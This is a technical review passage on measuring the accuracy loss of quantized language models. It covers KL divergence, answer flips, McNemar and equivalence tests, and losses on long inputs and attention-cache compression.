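The sum is never negative, although single terms can be, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Both models here prefer "red", so the preferred token is unchanged. If the baseline had instead given "red" 0.48 and "blue" 0.42, and the quantized model had swapped these probabilities, the preferred token would have changed with a divergence of only 0.008.

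Averaged over many positions, though, KL divergence and flips are closely correlated. Across the combinations of model and scheme that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 0.981, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Readers cannot work out from a correlation how many changed answers a particular KL value implies. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied this with 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Some were quantized, some had weights or whole layers removed, and some had random noise added. Felicio fed each copy the same text as its original and counted how often its most probable next token differed from the original's. Each difference counts as a flip, whether or not either token is correct.

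For one model on one kind of text, flips grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. If every error in a model's raw next-token scores doubles, the gap between the top two tokens shifts twice as much, but KL divergence roughly quadruples. Cutting KL divergence to a quarter therefore only roughly halves the number of flips.

The number of flips for a given KL value varied more than fourfold across models and texts. At an average of 0.01 nats, Felicio's figures imply changed choices at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. The main reason is that the same average divergence can be spread differently across tokens. A divergence of 0.01 on each of 100 tokens may change several choices, while a divergence of 1 on one token and none on the other 99 gives the same average but can change at most one choice. Mathematical solutions are closer to the second case, because models are nearly certain of most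 tokens in them.

Felicio recommends another measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, for comparing results across models or texts. In the example it is 0.10, the amount of probability that moved from "red" to "blue". Its average was close to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29.

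Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked the copy with more flips as better in 10.8% of these pairs, and total variation did so in 1.3%. Within a single model and text, KL divergence made this error in only 0.2% of pairs. The close match between total variation and flips is an observed pattern that need not always hold. In a later test on computer code, the typical ratio between the two was 0.91 for one new model.

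Some published KL figures are not comparable because researchers estimate them in different ways. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated KL divergence from the probabilities that models give to whole texts. The median divergence for 50 popular models was 0.44 bits per byte of text after 8-bit quantization and 0.49 after 4-bit, compared with 0.40 between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. On that scale, 8-bit quantization changes a model almost as much as 4-bit, but in the MMLU tests by Dutta and colleagues, the 8-bit bitsandbytes models had a third to three-fifths as many flips as the 4-bit ones.

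### Errors in small KL values

The closer a quantized model is to its baseline, the harder it is to compute the KL divergence between them accurately. Suppose the quantized model in the example had given the three tokens probabilities of 0.701, 0.199 and 0.100. The first two terms would be about −0.000999 and +0.001003, and the sum about 0.000003. Rounding to FP16 can change a number near 0.7 by up to 0.00024, which is far more than that sum. The computed result may be much too large, too small or negative.

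Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured this error in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with two 8-bit copies, one made with GPTQ and one with plain rounding, on 16,384 tokens. In FP16, PyTorch's usual routine understated the average divergence by 19.0% for the GPTQ copy and 4.4% for the rounded copy. It returned impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With one common averaging setting, it returned a divergence of exactly zero for both copies.

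Users often replace negative values with zero, but this leaves the other errors in place. Correcting the routine still left the average for the GPTQ copy 16.5% too high, because the probabilities had lost precision before they reached the routine. Yang and colleagues got accurate results by computing the divergence directly from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities.

These errors matter most for the models that developers are most likely to call lossless. A very small KL value is good evidence of a close match only if the method used to compute it is precise enough to measure values that small.

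### Does a changed answer matter?

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips indicate real damage. They gave the models MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations with two questions each, and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower on MT-Bench.

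The MT-Bench results are weaker evidence than they appear. Two of the quantized copies of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 higher than their baseline despite flip rates above 8%, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading. Noise can also lower scores. The copy of Llama-2-70B with 8-bit GPTQ weights lost 0.2 even though only 0.26% of its MMLU answers had flipped. All six copies of the 70B model were also compared with the same baseline score, so if noise had raised that score, every copy would look worse.

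The researchers also read the 70B model's answers themselves and found clear mistakes in those from the quantized versions. For example, when asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included some from 1954. But they present ten examples chosen from about thirty with similar problems, and acknowledge that their judgement was subjective.

One objection to the flip rate is that changes that don't damage a model also cause flips. Singh tested this on an unquantized copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B by changing only the test settings. Turning off the chat template, which formats a prompt as a conversation, flipped 32% of the model's GSM8K results and 21% of its MMLU results, and raised its MMLU score by 4.5 points. For comparison, ten quantized versions of the model flipped on an average of 28.7% of 200 GSM8K problems and 19.9% of 400 MMLU questions.

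An even larger effect came from the rule that the test software uses to find the final answer in a model's text. Switching to a stricter rule flipped 45.5% of the GSM8K results, all from right to wrong, although the text was the same. In a larger sample, the strict rule rejected many correct answers because they contained a dollar sign. This was an exploratory test of one small model, but it shows that a flip rate means little unless both models ran under the same settings. Even then, some flips may only reflect variation between runs of the same model.

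A high flip rate does not necessarily mean that a model has got worse. Felicio describes two copies of Google's Gemma-3-4B made by different pruning methods, which set some of the weights to zero. Their KL divergence and flip rates on GSM8K were nearly the same, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Many flips also occur on questions where the baseline had only a small margin between answers, so the correct answers that a quantized model loses were often lucky guesses rather than knowledge. Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips only a warning that behaviour has changed.

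That warning matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who only needs a certain average accuracy on a task much like the benchmark can largely ignore flips that balance out. Identical answers matter more when other parts of a system rely on them. Felicio's examples include stored answers that a system reuses and tests that check whether a new version behaves like the old one. Another is speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts tokens and the full model keeps those that match its own output. Each disagreement wastes some of the draft and slows the system down.

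Identical answers can also matter to the people a model makes decisions about. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 10,000 loan applications and replaces it with a quantized copy that has the same accuracy and a flip rate of 5%. The copy would correct 250 of the original's mistakes but misjudge 250 applicants whom the original had judged correctly.

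## Testing whether a small score difference is real

A quantized model that scores half a point below its baseline may be slightly worse, or it may have got a few more questions wrong by chance. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a statistical test to distinguish these cases. They ran compressed models on Leaderboard V2, the suite of harder tasks that Kurtić and colleagues also used. Its six tasks contain 25,282 questions, enough to detect losses of a few tenths of a point.

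### Flips between identical models

Answers can flip even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in BF16, then ran it four more times: with the same command, with different serving software, on one graphics processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. The model always chose its most probable next token, so in theory all five runs should have produced the same answers. But 1.3% of the answers flipped in the run that repeated the command, and 2.4–2.8% flipped in the other three runs.

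The cause is rounding in the arithmetic. At limited precision, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can vary with the hardware, the software and the other requests being processed at the same time. Even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and one different token can change everything the model writes after it. That is probably why 328 of the 331 flips in the exact repeat came from the advanced mathematics test, where the model writes out a solution. Four of the other five tests had no flips.

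Such flips largely cancel out. All four reruns had average scores within 0.15 points of the first run's. The flips also don't happen in every setup. When Patodiya (2026) tested coding models on a laptop in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, every repeated run produced exactly the same text, possibly because a laptop working through one task at a time always does its sums in the same order.

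The flip rate of a quantized copy may therefore include flips that quantization didn't cause. The rate was 8.7% for the 8B model in FP8, well above the rate for reruns, but 3.2% for a 70B model in FP8. Kübler and colleagues did not rerun the original 70B model, so it is unclear how many of its flips FP8 caused.

### Weighing losses against gains

The test dates from 1947 and is named after the statistician Quinn McNemar. It uses only the flips, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the copy is as good as its baseline, each flip is as likely to be a gain (wrong to right) as a loss (right to wrong). The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many losses as the copy had if a fair coin toss decided each flip. By convention, researchers call a drop in score significant if the p-value is below 5%.

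One of the settings that Kübler and colleagues tested was Llama-3.1-8B with its original weights but an 8-bit attention cache. It had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, which makes 2,283 flips and 199 more losses than gains. That is 0.79% of the 25,282 questions, so the score fell by 0.79 points. With fair coins, the gap between losses and gains would typically be about √2,283, or 48. The observed gap is about four times as large:

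z = (1,241 − 1,042) / √2,283 ≈ 4.2

The p-value is about 0.00002, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large. Half of the net loss came from advanced mathematics (448 losses and 347 gains), and most of the rest came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This setting also ran the attention calculation in 8 bits, so storing the cache in fewer bits may not be the only cause.

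Both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. A simpler method, which treats the scores as independent, as though each model had answered its own random set of questions, would have missed this loss. By that method the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, and the usual 95% interval includes zero. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical copy, with about 50% accuracy and 10% flips, the independent method overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

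### Which copies are detectably worse

The table gives Kübler and colleagues' results for 13 compressed models or settings. The score changes are in points, and the 90% intervals are calculated from the losses and gains that the researchers list for each.

| Model | Copy | Change in score | 90% interval | Flip rate | Flagged as worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | FP8, static scales | +0.04 | −0.26 to +0.35 | 8.7% | No |
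| Llama-3.1-8B | FP8, dynamic scales | −0.05 | −0.33 to +0.24 | 7.6% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | W8A8 (INT8) | −0.02 | −0.30 to +0.26 | 7.5% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | W8A16 | −0.11 | −0.33 to +0.11 | 4.5% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8-bit cache | −0.79 | −1.10 to −0.48 | 9.0% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | W4A16 | −1.73 | −2.10 to −1.36 | 12.6% | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | FP8, dynamic scales | −0.20 | −0.40 to +0.01 | 3.2% | No |
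| Llama-3.3-70B | 8-bit cache | −0.29 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 4.2% | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | W8A8 (INT8) | −0.61 | −0.84 to −0.37 | 4.2% | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | W4A16 | −39.46 | −40.2 to −38.8 | 53.1% | Yes |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | FP8, dynamic scales | −0.09 | −0.36 to +0.18 | 6.8% | No |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | W4A16 | −0.87 | −1.20 to −0.53 | 10.6% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Pruned and distilled | −2.59 | −3.07 to −2.12 | 21.0% | Yes |

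The researchers calculated three p-values for each copy. The first pools the flips from all six tests, the second looks for a clear loss on any single test, and the third combines the p-values of the separate tests. They flagged a copy if any of the three was below 5%. Checking three p-values instead of one raises the false alarm rate to as much as 15% in theory, though the rate was lower in the team's simulations.

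The W8A16 copy may be one of them. Its pooled p-value was 0.21, and the flag seems to come mainly from GPQA, where the copy had 17 losses and 4 gains. The INT8 copy of the same model, which rounds the activations as well as the weights, showed no such loss.

The 4-bit 70B model's drop from 57.2% to 17.7% probably has little to do with its 4-bit weights. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, the software that ran the models, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same copy in other software. A copy that scores well in a developer's tests can therefore still fail in the software a user runs.

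The FP8 results support the "lossless" verdict of Kurtić and colleagues, and the 4-bit results show a real loss that their averages had already suggested. The new information is mostly about small losses. Ignoring differences under 2 points, a rule of thumb that Kübler and colleagues take from Dutta and colleagues, would have missed the effect of the 8-bit cache on both models. Counting flips would not have helped much either, because the 8B model's flip rate was almost the same in FP8, which did no measurable harm, as with the 8-bit cache, which did. The flip rate is still useful because it can reveal losses and gains that balance out, which the McNemar test can't detect.

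### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

A test can fail to find a loss because there is none or because it had too few questions. Patodiya tested 24 files of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models from Alibaba, on 542 Python tasks. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, a widely used "4-bit" file scored 3.3 points below the 16-bit original. After a correction for testing four model sizes at once, the p-value was 0.14, so the difference was not significant. But the 90% interval ran from a loss of 0.9 points to a loss of 5.7, so the result is little evidence that the file matches the original.

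To show parity, the tester starts by assuming that the models differ by enough to matter, then looks for evidence against that assumption. This requires choosing an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and checking whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

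By this standard, the 8B model with the 8-bit cache is detectably worse than the original but equivalent to it within 2 points. The test does not show equivalence within 1 point, because the interval extends to a loss of 1.10. The 70B model with the same kind of cache is also detectably worse, but its interval fits inside a 1-point margin, so the loss may be too small to matter.

All four FP8 intervals lie within half a point of zero. This is much better evidence of parity than finding no statistically significant loss, but it applies only to the average over these six tests.

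The choice of margin matters, and Patodiya acknowledges in the paper that the 3-point margin was chosen after seeing the data. The table compares the "4-bit" files with the most precise version tested at each size. These files actually store about 5 bits per weight, or 6.35 in the smallest model.

| Model size | Compared with | Change in score | 90% interval | Verdict at 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
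| 0.5B | 16-bit | −3.3 | −5.7 to −0.9 | Parity not shown |
| 1.5B | 16-bit | +0.2 | −2.2 to +2.6 | Equivalent |
| 3B | 16-bit | +1.3 | −0.6 to +3.1 | Not worse by 3 points |
| 7B | 8-bit | −0.7 | −2.6 to +1.1 | Equivalent |

With a 2-point margin, neither the 1.5B nor the 7B file would count as equivalent. Patodiya defends a 3-point margin because it is smaller than the gain from moving from the 3B to the 7B model, which was at least 5.2 points in the same format. That reason is sensible, but it is safer to choose the margin before seeing the intervals, because afterward someone can nearly always find a sensible reason for a margin that contains them.

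### How many questions a parity test needs

Singh gives a formula for planning such a test:

n = 6.18 × flip rate / margin²

Here n is the number of questions, and the flip rate and margin are fractions. In the public test records that Singh collected, the typical flip rate on MMLU was 0.14, so a margin of 2 points (0.02) requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 8,656.

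The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If the copy is really 1 point worse, a 2-point margin leaves only 1 point of room, and the test again needs about 8,700 questions. Even with no true difference, the formula gives somewhat too few questions. Singh intends it to give an equivalent copy an 80% chance of passing, and the factor of 6.18 does so if the test only has to rule out a loss. An equivalence test must also rule out a gain, which lowers the chance to about 60%. Restoring it to 80% takes a factor of 8.56, or about 3,000 MMLU questions.

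Harder tests don't necessarily need more questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but its flip rate was typically only 0.048, so Singh puts the number of questions needed at 749. The number for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, is 800, but IFEval has only 541 prompts. It is therefore too small on its own to show that a typical copy matches its original within 2 points.

Many published comparisons are inconclusive for this reason. About 71% of the 1,707 pairs in Singh's atlas showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

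One can also turn the calculation around and ask how large a loss a given test could detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use this formula:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √(flip rate / n)

With a flip rate of 10%, a 100-question test can reliably detect only differences of at least 8.9 points, and a 500-question test only differences of at least 4.0 points. The researchers compared four older models, of 2.7 to 7 billion weights, with their 4-bit copies on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The scores differed by at most 3.2 points, so all 16 differences were too small for the test to detect reliably.

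The 10% flip rate was an assumption, because Zhuang and colleagues had not kept the answers to individual questions and so could not count flips or run a McNemar test. At a flip rate of 5%, the threshold would fall to 2.8 points, and the largest of the 16 differences would exceed it. The two 7B models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points in all eight of their comparisons. This consistency is weak evidence of a small real effect, but reliably detecting a loss of 0.8 points at a flip rate of 10% would take about 12,000 questions.

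Repeating the same questions does not provide the evidence that new questions would. Suppose a copy has 12 losses and 6 gains, which gives a p-value of 0.12. Adding up ten identical runs gives 120 losses and 60 gains, and the p-value drops below 0.00001, even though the repeats add no information. For models that answer with some randomness, Kübler and colleagues therefore average each question's results over all runs before comparing the models.

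Testers can save money by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness in its choice of words. It was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Dropping those questions would have cut the cost by about half while keeping 86% of the flips in the 4-bit copy and 89% of those with the 8-bit cache. However, the score on the remaining questions would no longer be a normal benchmark score, and any margin set in points would have to be adjusted for the smaller set.

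### Other copies and other scoring rules

Even a large and careful test covers only the copy tested. Singh used GPTQ and AWQ to make 4-bit copies of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. He repeated this with five random seeds, each drawing a different calibration set of 128 passages from the same web text. Both methods used the same passages for a given seed. He then compared the methods on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, GPTQ scored higher with some seeds and AWQ with others.

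Three of those five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions and ordinary sampling noise was about as large as the effect of the seed. The MMLU results are more reliable because changing the seed moved scores more than sampling noise would in all four models. The winner changed in two of them. The GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B differed by 6.4 points on MMLU, though only the choice of passages had changed. Apart from the 70B model with the suspected bug, none of the 13 copies in the first table lost that much. Averages over all five seeds were more stable, so testing a claim about a method, rather than a single file, requires several copies.

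How a test is scored can matter more than any of this. In tests by Singh, changing only the answer-extraction rule raised one unquantized model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kübler and colleagues had to leave advanced mathematics out of their 70B results because a similar scoring problem gave even the original model a score near zero. Zhuang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt template moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, but with only 50 questions per template, that is a difference of one to five answers.

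If the developer scored the baseline and the copy under different rules, even a very small p-value means little, because no significance test corrects for such errors.

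## Quantized models on long inputs

Most benchmark questions in the earlier tests are short. A contract, a code base or a novel can fill 100,000 tokens, and the answer to a question about it may depend on one sentence. An error that is harmless on a short question could matter much more on an input this long.

### How a small error could grow with length

Before a model produces a token, its attention mechanism compares the current position with every earlier token, using the keys stored in the cache. Each comparison gives a score. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to get weights that add up to 1. A token with a weight near 1 dominates the attention mechanism's output.

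Suppose one relevant token has a score of 12 and all the others have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

weight = e^12 / (e^12 + number of other tokens)

The table shows what happens if rounding lowers its score from 12 to 11.

| Other tokens | Weight at score 12 | Weight at score 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 98% | 94% |
| 128,000 | 56% | 32% |

The same error lowers the relevant token's attention weight by 4 points in the short text and 24 in the long one. A quantized cache also adds an error to every other stored key, and with 128,000 tokens there are more chances for an irrelevant one to get a high score by accident. Quantizing the model's weights can have a similar effect, because the model uses them to compute the keys.

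This example covers a single attention calculation. A real model runs many, in parallel and in sequence, and the others may compensate for the error. The example shows how longer inputs could amplify rounding errors, but it doesn't establish that they do in any particular model.

Engineers traced one failure on long inputs to imprecise addition. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues describe a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find a fact planted in a long, irrelevant text. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 91% in BF16 but 13% with an FP8 cache and FP8 attention on Nvidia's Hopper processors. To combine the stored values, the processor adds up one product for every token, and Hopper kept the running total with too little precision. When the engineers moved the partial sums into true 32-bit storage, accuracy rose to 89%.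 The cache was still in 8 bits, so the addition had caused nearly all of the loss. A short test would have missed the problem because it involves far fewer additions.

### Losses at 64,000 tokens and beyond

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) compared five models with their quantized versions: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen-2.5 7B, 32B and 72B. They used two 8-bit methods (FP8, and GPTQ with 8-bit weights) and three methods with 4-bit weights (AWQ, GPTQ and the bitsandbytes format NF4).

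The tests contained about 9,700 examples. Three had long inputs:

- RULER asks for values hidden in English text, some of them random strings of 32 characters.
- ONERULER has similar tasks in 26 languages. In one of its two tasks, the text does not contain the answer and the model must say so.
- NoCha gives a model a whole book and a pair of claims about it, one true and one false. The model must judge both correctly.

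The other two tests asked for biographies and short stories, which typically ran to 250–650 tokens.

Averaged across all five tests, one 8-bit method lost 0.2 points and the other lost 0.8, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. AWQ lost 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. The paper shows these losses with a per cent sign, but they are differences in points.

The largest loss was on ONERULER, where Llama-3.1-70B in NF4 scored 59 points below its baseline, averaged over inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. (The paper's appendix puts the drop at 66 points.) Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same test. The 59-point figure is clearer than the one in the abstract, which contrasts the two models using a 32% drop for Llama "on the same task". The body of the paper describes the 32% as an average over all tasks, but even that is hard to reconcile with the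 separate results, because Llama lost less than 10 points on RULER.

The loss can't be predicted from the model or the method alone. Llama-3.1-8B in NF4 lost 30.7 points on RULER, yet it did better on ONERULER than any other quantized version of that model. NF4 barely affected Qwen-2.5-72B on ONERULER, but the same model lost 10.3 points on RULER with 4-bit GPTQ.

Losses generally grew with input length. On RULER, every method scored close to the baseline at 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the average loss for a 4-bit method reached 23 points. AWQ had no detectable loss at 64,000 tokens but a clear one at 128,000. Length can't be the only cause, because NF4 was already significantly worse than the baseline on ONERULER at 8,000 tokens. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the rotations that models use to encode each token's position, but they did not test this.

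The 8-bit results are encouraging, but they don't show that 8-bit models match their originals. FP8's loss on RULER was nearly significant (p = 0.07 after correction for 15 comparisons), and the statistical model did not pair answers to the same question, which makes small losses harder to detect. Llama-3.1-70B also scored 11.1 points lower on NoCha when quantized with 8-bit GPTQ. That drop is hard to interpret because the baselines averaged only about 30% and guessing would give 25%.

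ONERULER also showed larger losses in languages other than English. On the two longer input lengths, the 4-bit methods lost 2.1–4.6 points in English. In other languages with plenty of online text, GPTQ lost 3.8 points and NF4 lost 14. In four languages with little online text (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil), AWQ lost 4.7 points and NF4 lost 8.4. The 8-bit methods stayed within 2 points of the baseline in all three groups.

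One model probably accounts for most of the NF4 loss in other languages. A drop of 59 points in one of five models lowers the five-model average by about 12 points, which is close to the whole NF4 loss. The researchers found no consistent difference between languages with a lot of online text and those with little, or between Latin and other scripts.

In the biographies, the 4-bit methods lowered the factuality score by only 1.3–2.1 points, mostly because the models more often gave answers with no checkable claims. Llama-3.1-70B gave such answers 29% of the time in BF16 and 52% in NF4. The smaller models wrote less coherent stories when quantized, but models quantized with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ followed instructions about as well as the baseline.

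### Why Red Hat found almost no loss

Red Hat reached a much more favourable conclusion in a blog post, *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?* The post is dated 3 February 2024, but it must be later, probably from 2025, because it tests Llama-3.1 models, which Meta released in July 2024, and cites the paper by Kurtić and colleagues from that November.

The company ran nearly 200,000 evaluations on RULER, using Llama-3.1 8B and 70B in FP8, INT8 and INT4. It reports that the quantized models kept over 99% of the baseline's accuracy on inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the INT4 version of the 8B model kept 85%, and that of the 70B model kept 88%.

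| | Mekala and colleagues | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, 7B to 72B | Llama-3.1, 8B and 70B |
| 4-bit methods | AWQ, GPTQ, NF4 | GPTQ |
| Long-input tests | Three RULER retrieval tasks, ONERULER, NoCha | RULER's full set: retrieval, tracing, aggregation, question answering |
| Main result covers | 64,000 and 128,000 tokens | 4,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Unit | Points lost | Recovery |

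For Llama-3.1 in FP8 and in 4-bit GPTQ, Mekala and colleagues used the same copies that Kurtić and colleagues had made and tested, so better quantization by Red Hat doesn't explain the difference. Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares only similar tests. The largest losses came from NF4, which Red Hat didn't test. Both studies found that 8-bit copies held up well and that 4-bit copies did worse at 128,000 tokens.

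Results differ between studies even for the same quantized model on RULER. Mekala and colleagues found that the 8B model in 4-bit GPTQ lost 21.2 points, averaged over 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Red Hat's figures imply an average loss of about 5 points over the same two lengths, since the quantized model lost almost nothing at 64,000 tokens and the original scored below 65 at 128,000. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of tasks. Mekala and colleagues used only retrieval tasks, including exact recall of random strings, while Red Hat's average includes tasks that may depend less on finding one exact item.

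Red Hat cautions against drawing conclusions from the INT4 results at 128,000 tokens, because recovery is noisy when even the baseline does poorly. But chance is unlikely to explain the drop of 8 to 10 points. The number of evaluations works out to about 4,000 questions for each model, format and length, and the usual sampling error on a test of that size is far smaller. Red Hat's better argument is that these models are unsuitable for such long inputs even before quantization. Someone who uses them at that length will still get worse answers from the INT4 copy.

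### Similar facts that compete

A long text is harder to search when it contains many passages that resemble the right one. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, tested this separately from length. In each prompt, they stated a person's mood, job, favourite colour or favourite animal, changed it repeatedly, and then asked for the latest value. The longest prompts had only a few hundred tokens.

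The table compares the accuracy of three models with that of copies quantized using bitsandbytes. For each model, it shows accuracy at the number of stated values that gave the most statistical power.

| Model | Values stated | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

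The losses were significant for all three 4-bit copies and for the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Phi. Qwen's 4-bit copy got 40 questions wrong that the original got right, and got only 2 right that the original got wrong. The losses did not show in averages over all the tests, where Phi's 4-bit copy scored higher than the original, at 59.5% against 57.2%.

When the changing values were numbers, such as a temperature or a share price, the 4-bit copies instead did slightly better relative to the originals as updates accumulated. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati argue that rounding blurs the differences between similar words, while arbitrary numbers are harder to confuse.

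Their evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because they did not measure how the models represent the words internally. The 4-bit copies returned an outdated value in 24.6% of trials, compared with 21.5% for the originals. But more than 99% of errors at every precision were outdated values, so this is largely the same loss of accuracy counted in another way. The study does show that a 4-bit copy can lose track of changing facts in quite a short text, at least with bitsandbytes. The same could happen in a long conversation in which a user keeps revising a plan.

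### Compressing the attention cache

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared the effects of quantizing the cache and quantizing the weights on retrieval tasks of up to 16,000 tokens and multi-document questions of up to 6,000 tokens. At the same number of bits, most models lost more performance from quantizing the cache than from quantizing the weights. Both losses were larger on longer texts.

The effect of quantizing the cache varied widely between model families. LongChat lost accuracy even with an 8-bit cache, Vicuna handled long texts well with an 8-bit cache but not a 4-bit one, and Mistral showed no loss at 4 bits. Li and colleagues recommended a 4-bit cache for texts under 4,000 tokens and an 8-bit cache for longer ones. These models are now old, and later methods have compressed the cache to 2 or 3 bits.

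Easy tests can make cache quantization look perfect. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) reports that its 2-bit cache found a single planted fact every time at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, in all five models. The uncompressed cache and the competing methods also scored 100%, so the test could not show any difference between them.

Averages can hide losses on individual tasks here too. *KVLinC* (2025) tests models on LongBench, a set of tasks that use real documents, with the cache quantized to about 2.5 bits using KIVI. Qwen-2.5-3B's average fell from 31.4 to 28.0, but its score for finding the right passage fell from 42.8 to 31.2. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 1.0 point on average and 3.1 on that task.

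On harder tests, quantized models lose more accuracy as inputs get longer. With the 2-bit cache proposed in *WUSH-KV* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 97.4% on RULER's retrieval tasks at 4,000 tokens and 57.3% at 128,000. The uncompressed model probably does worse on longer inputs too, but *WUSH-KV* reports that the 2-bit version stayed close to it only up to 8,000 tokens.

TurboQuant, a cache compression method that drew wide attention for saving memory, has had several outside tests. *D-Quant* (2026) ran it at about 2.2 bits on RULER. Over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 77.8, compared with 89.7 in BF16, and Qwen3-8B averaged 54.5, compared with 87.3. At 3.5 bits, *AnchorKV* (2026) found that TurboQuant stayed close to the uncompressed cache on LongBench and on RULER at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Both papers propose rival methods, which look better if TurboQuant does badly,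 so the favourable result at 3.5 bits is more convincing.

In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested larger models on longer inputs. They point out that most earlier results came from small models on short tests. The table gives Qwen3-30B's scores on MRCR, a test of retrieval from long conversations, combined across inputs of up to 256,000 tokens.

| Cache | Score | Change in points |
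|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 45.8 | |
| FP8 | 43.1 | −2.7 |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 43.0 | −2.8 |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit keys and values | 42.3 | −3.5 |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and 4-bit values | 33.5 | −12.3 |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and values | 31.2 | −14.6 |

The two versions with 3-bit keys lost about 30% of the baseline's score, mostly at 128,000 tokens and above. One of them also averages 3.5 bits, so the good result in *AnchorKV* may not hold beyond the 64,000 tokens tested there. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) also found TurboQuant less robust than other cache quantization methods, but concluded that compression does not necessarily reduce quality and that its effect depends heavily on the task.

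Kurtić and colleagues call the accuracy loss from FP8 negligible because the difference from the baseline score is within the normal variation between runs. That doesn't rule out a real loss of 2 or 3 points. An 8-bit cache had already caused a small but significant loss on the shorter questions of Leaderboard V2.

Results for other models were better. In the vLLM tests by Kübler and colleagues, which used the corrected addition, Llama-3.3-70B with an FP8 cache kept 97–98% of its MRCR score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B matched its baseline's combined score on inputs of up to a million tokens, although its results on the longest inputs varied. These tests fixed every scale at 1, the simplest setting, so scales chosen from a calibration set might preserve more accuracy.

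## Quantized models on long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes for more than 10,000 tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so if quantization changes one token, it can alter all the text that follows. A different word is often harmless, but a wrong digit or a different choice of method can change the whole solution.

### How errors could add up

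Suppose a solution takes n steps, and each step has an independent chance e of a mistake that ruins the answer. Then

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

If quantization doubles the error rate per step, e, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of a correct answer falls by 2 points over 20 steps, from 98% to 96%, and by 15 points over 200 steps, from 82% to 67%.

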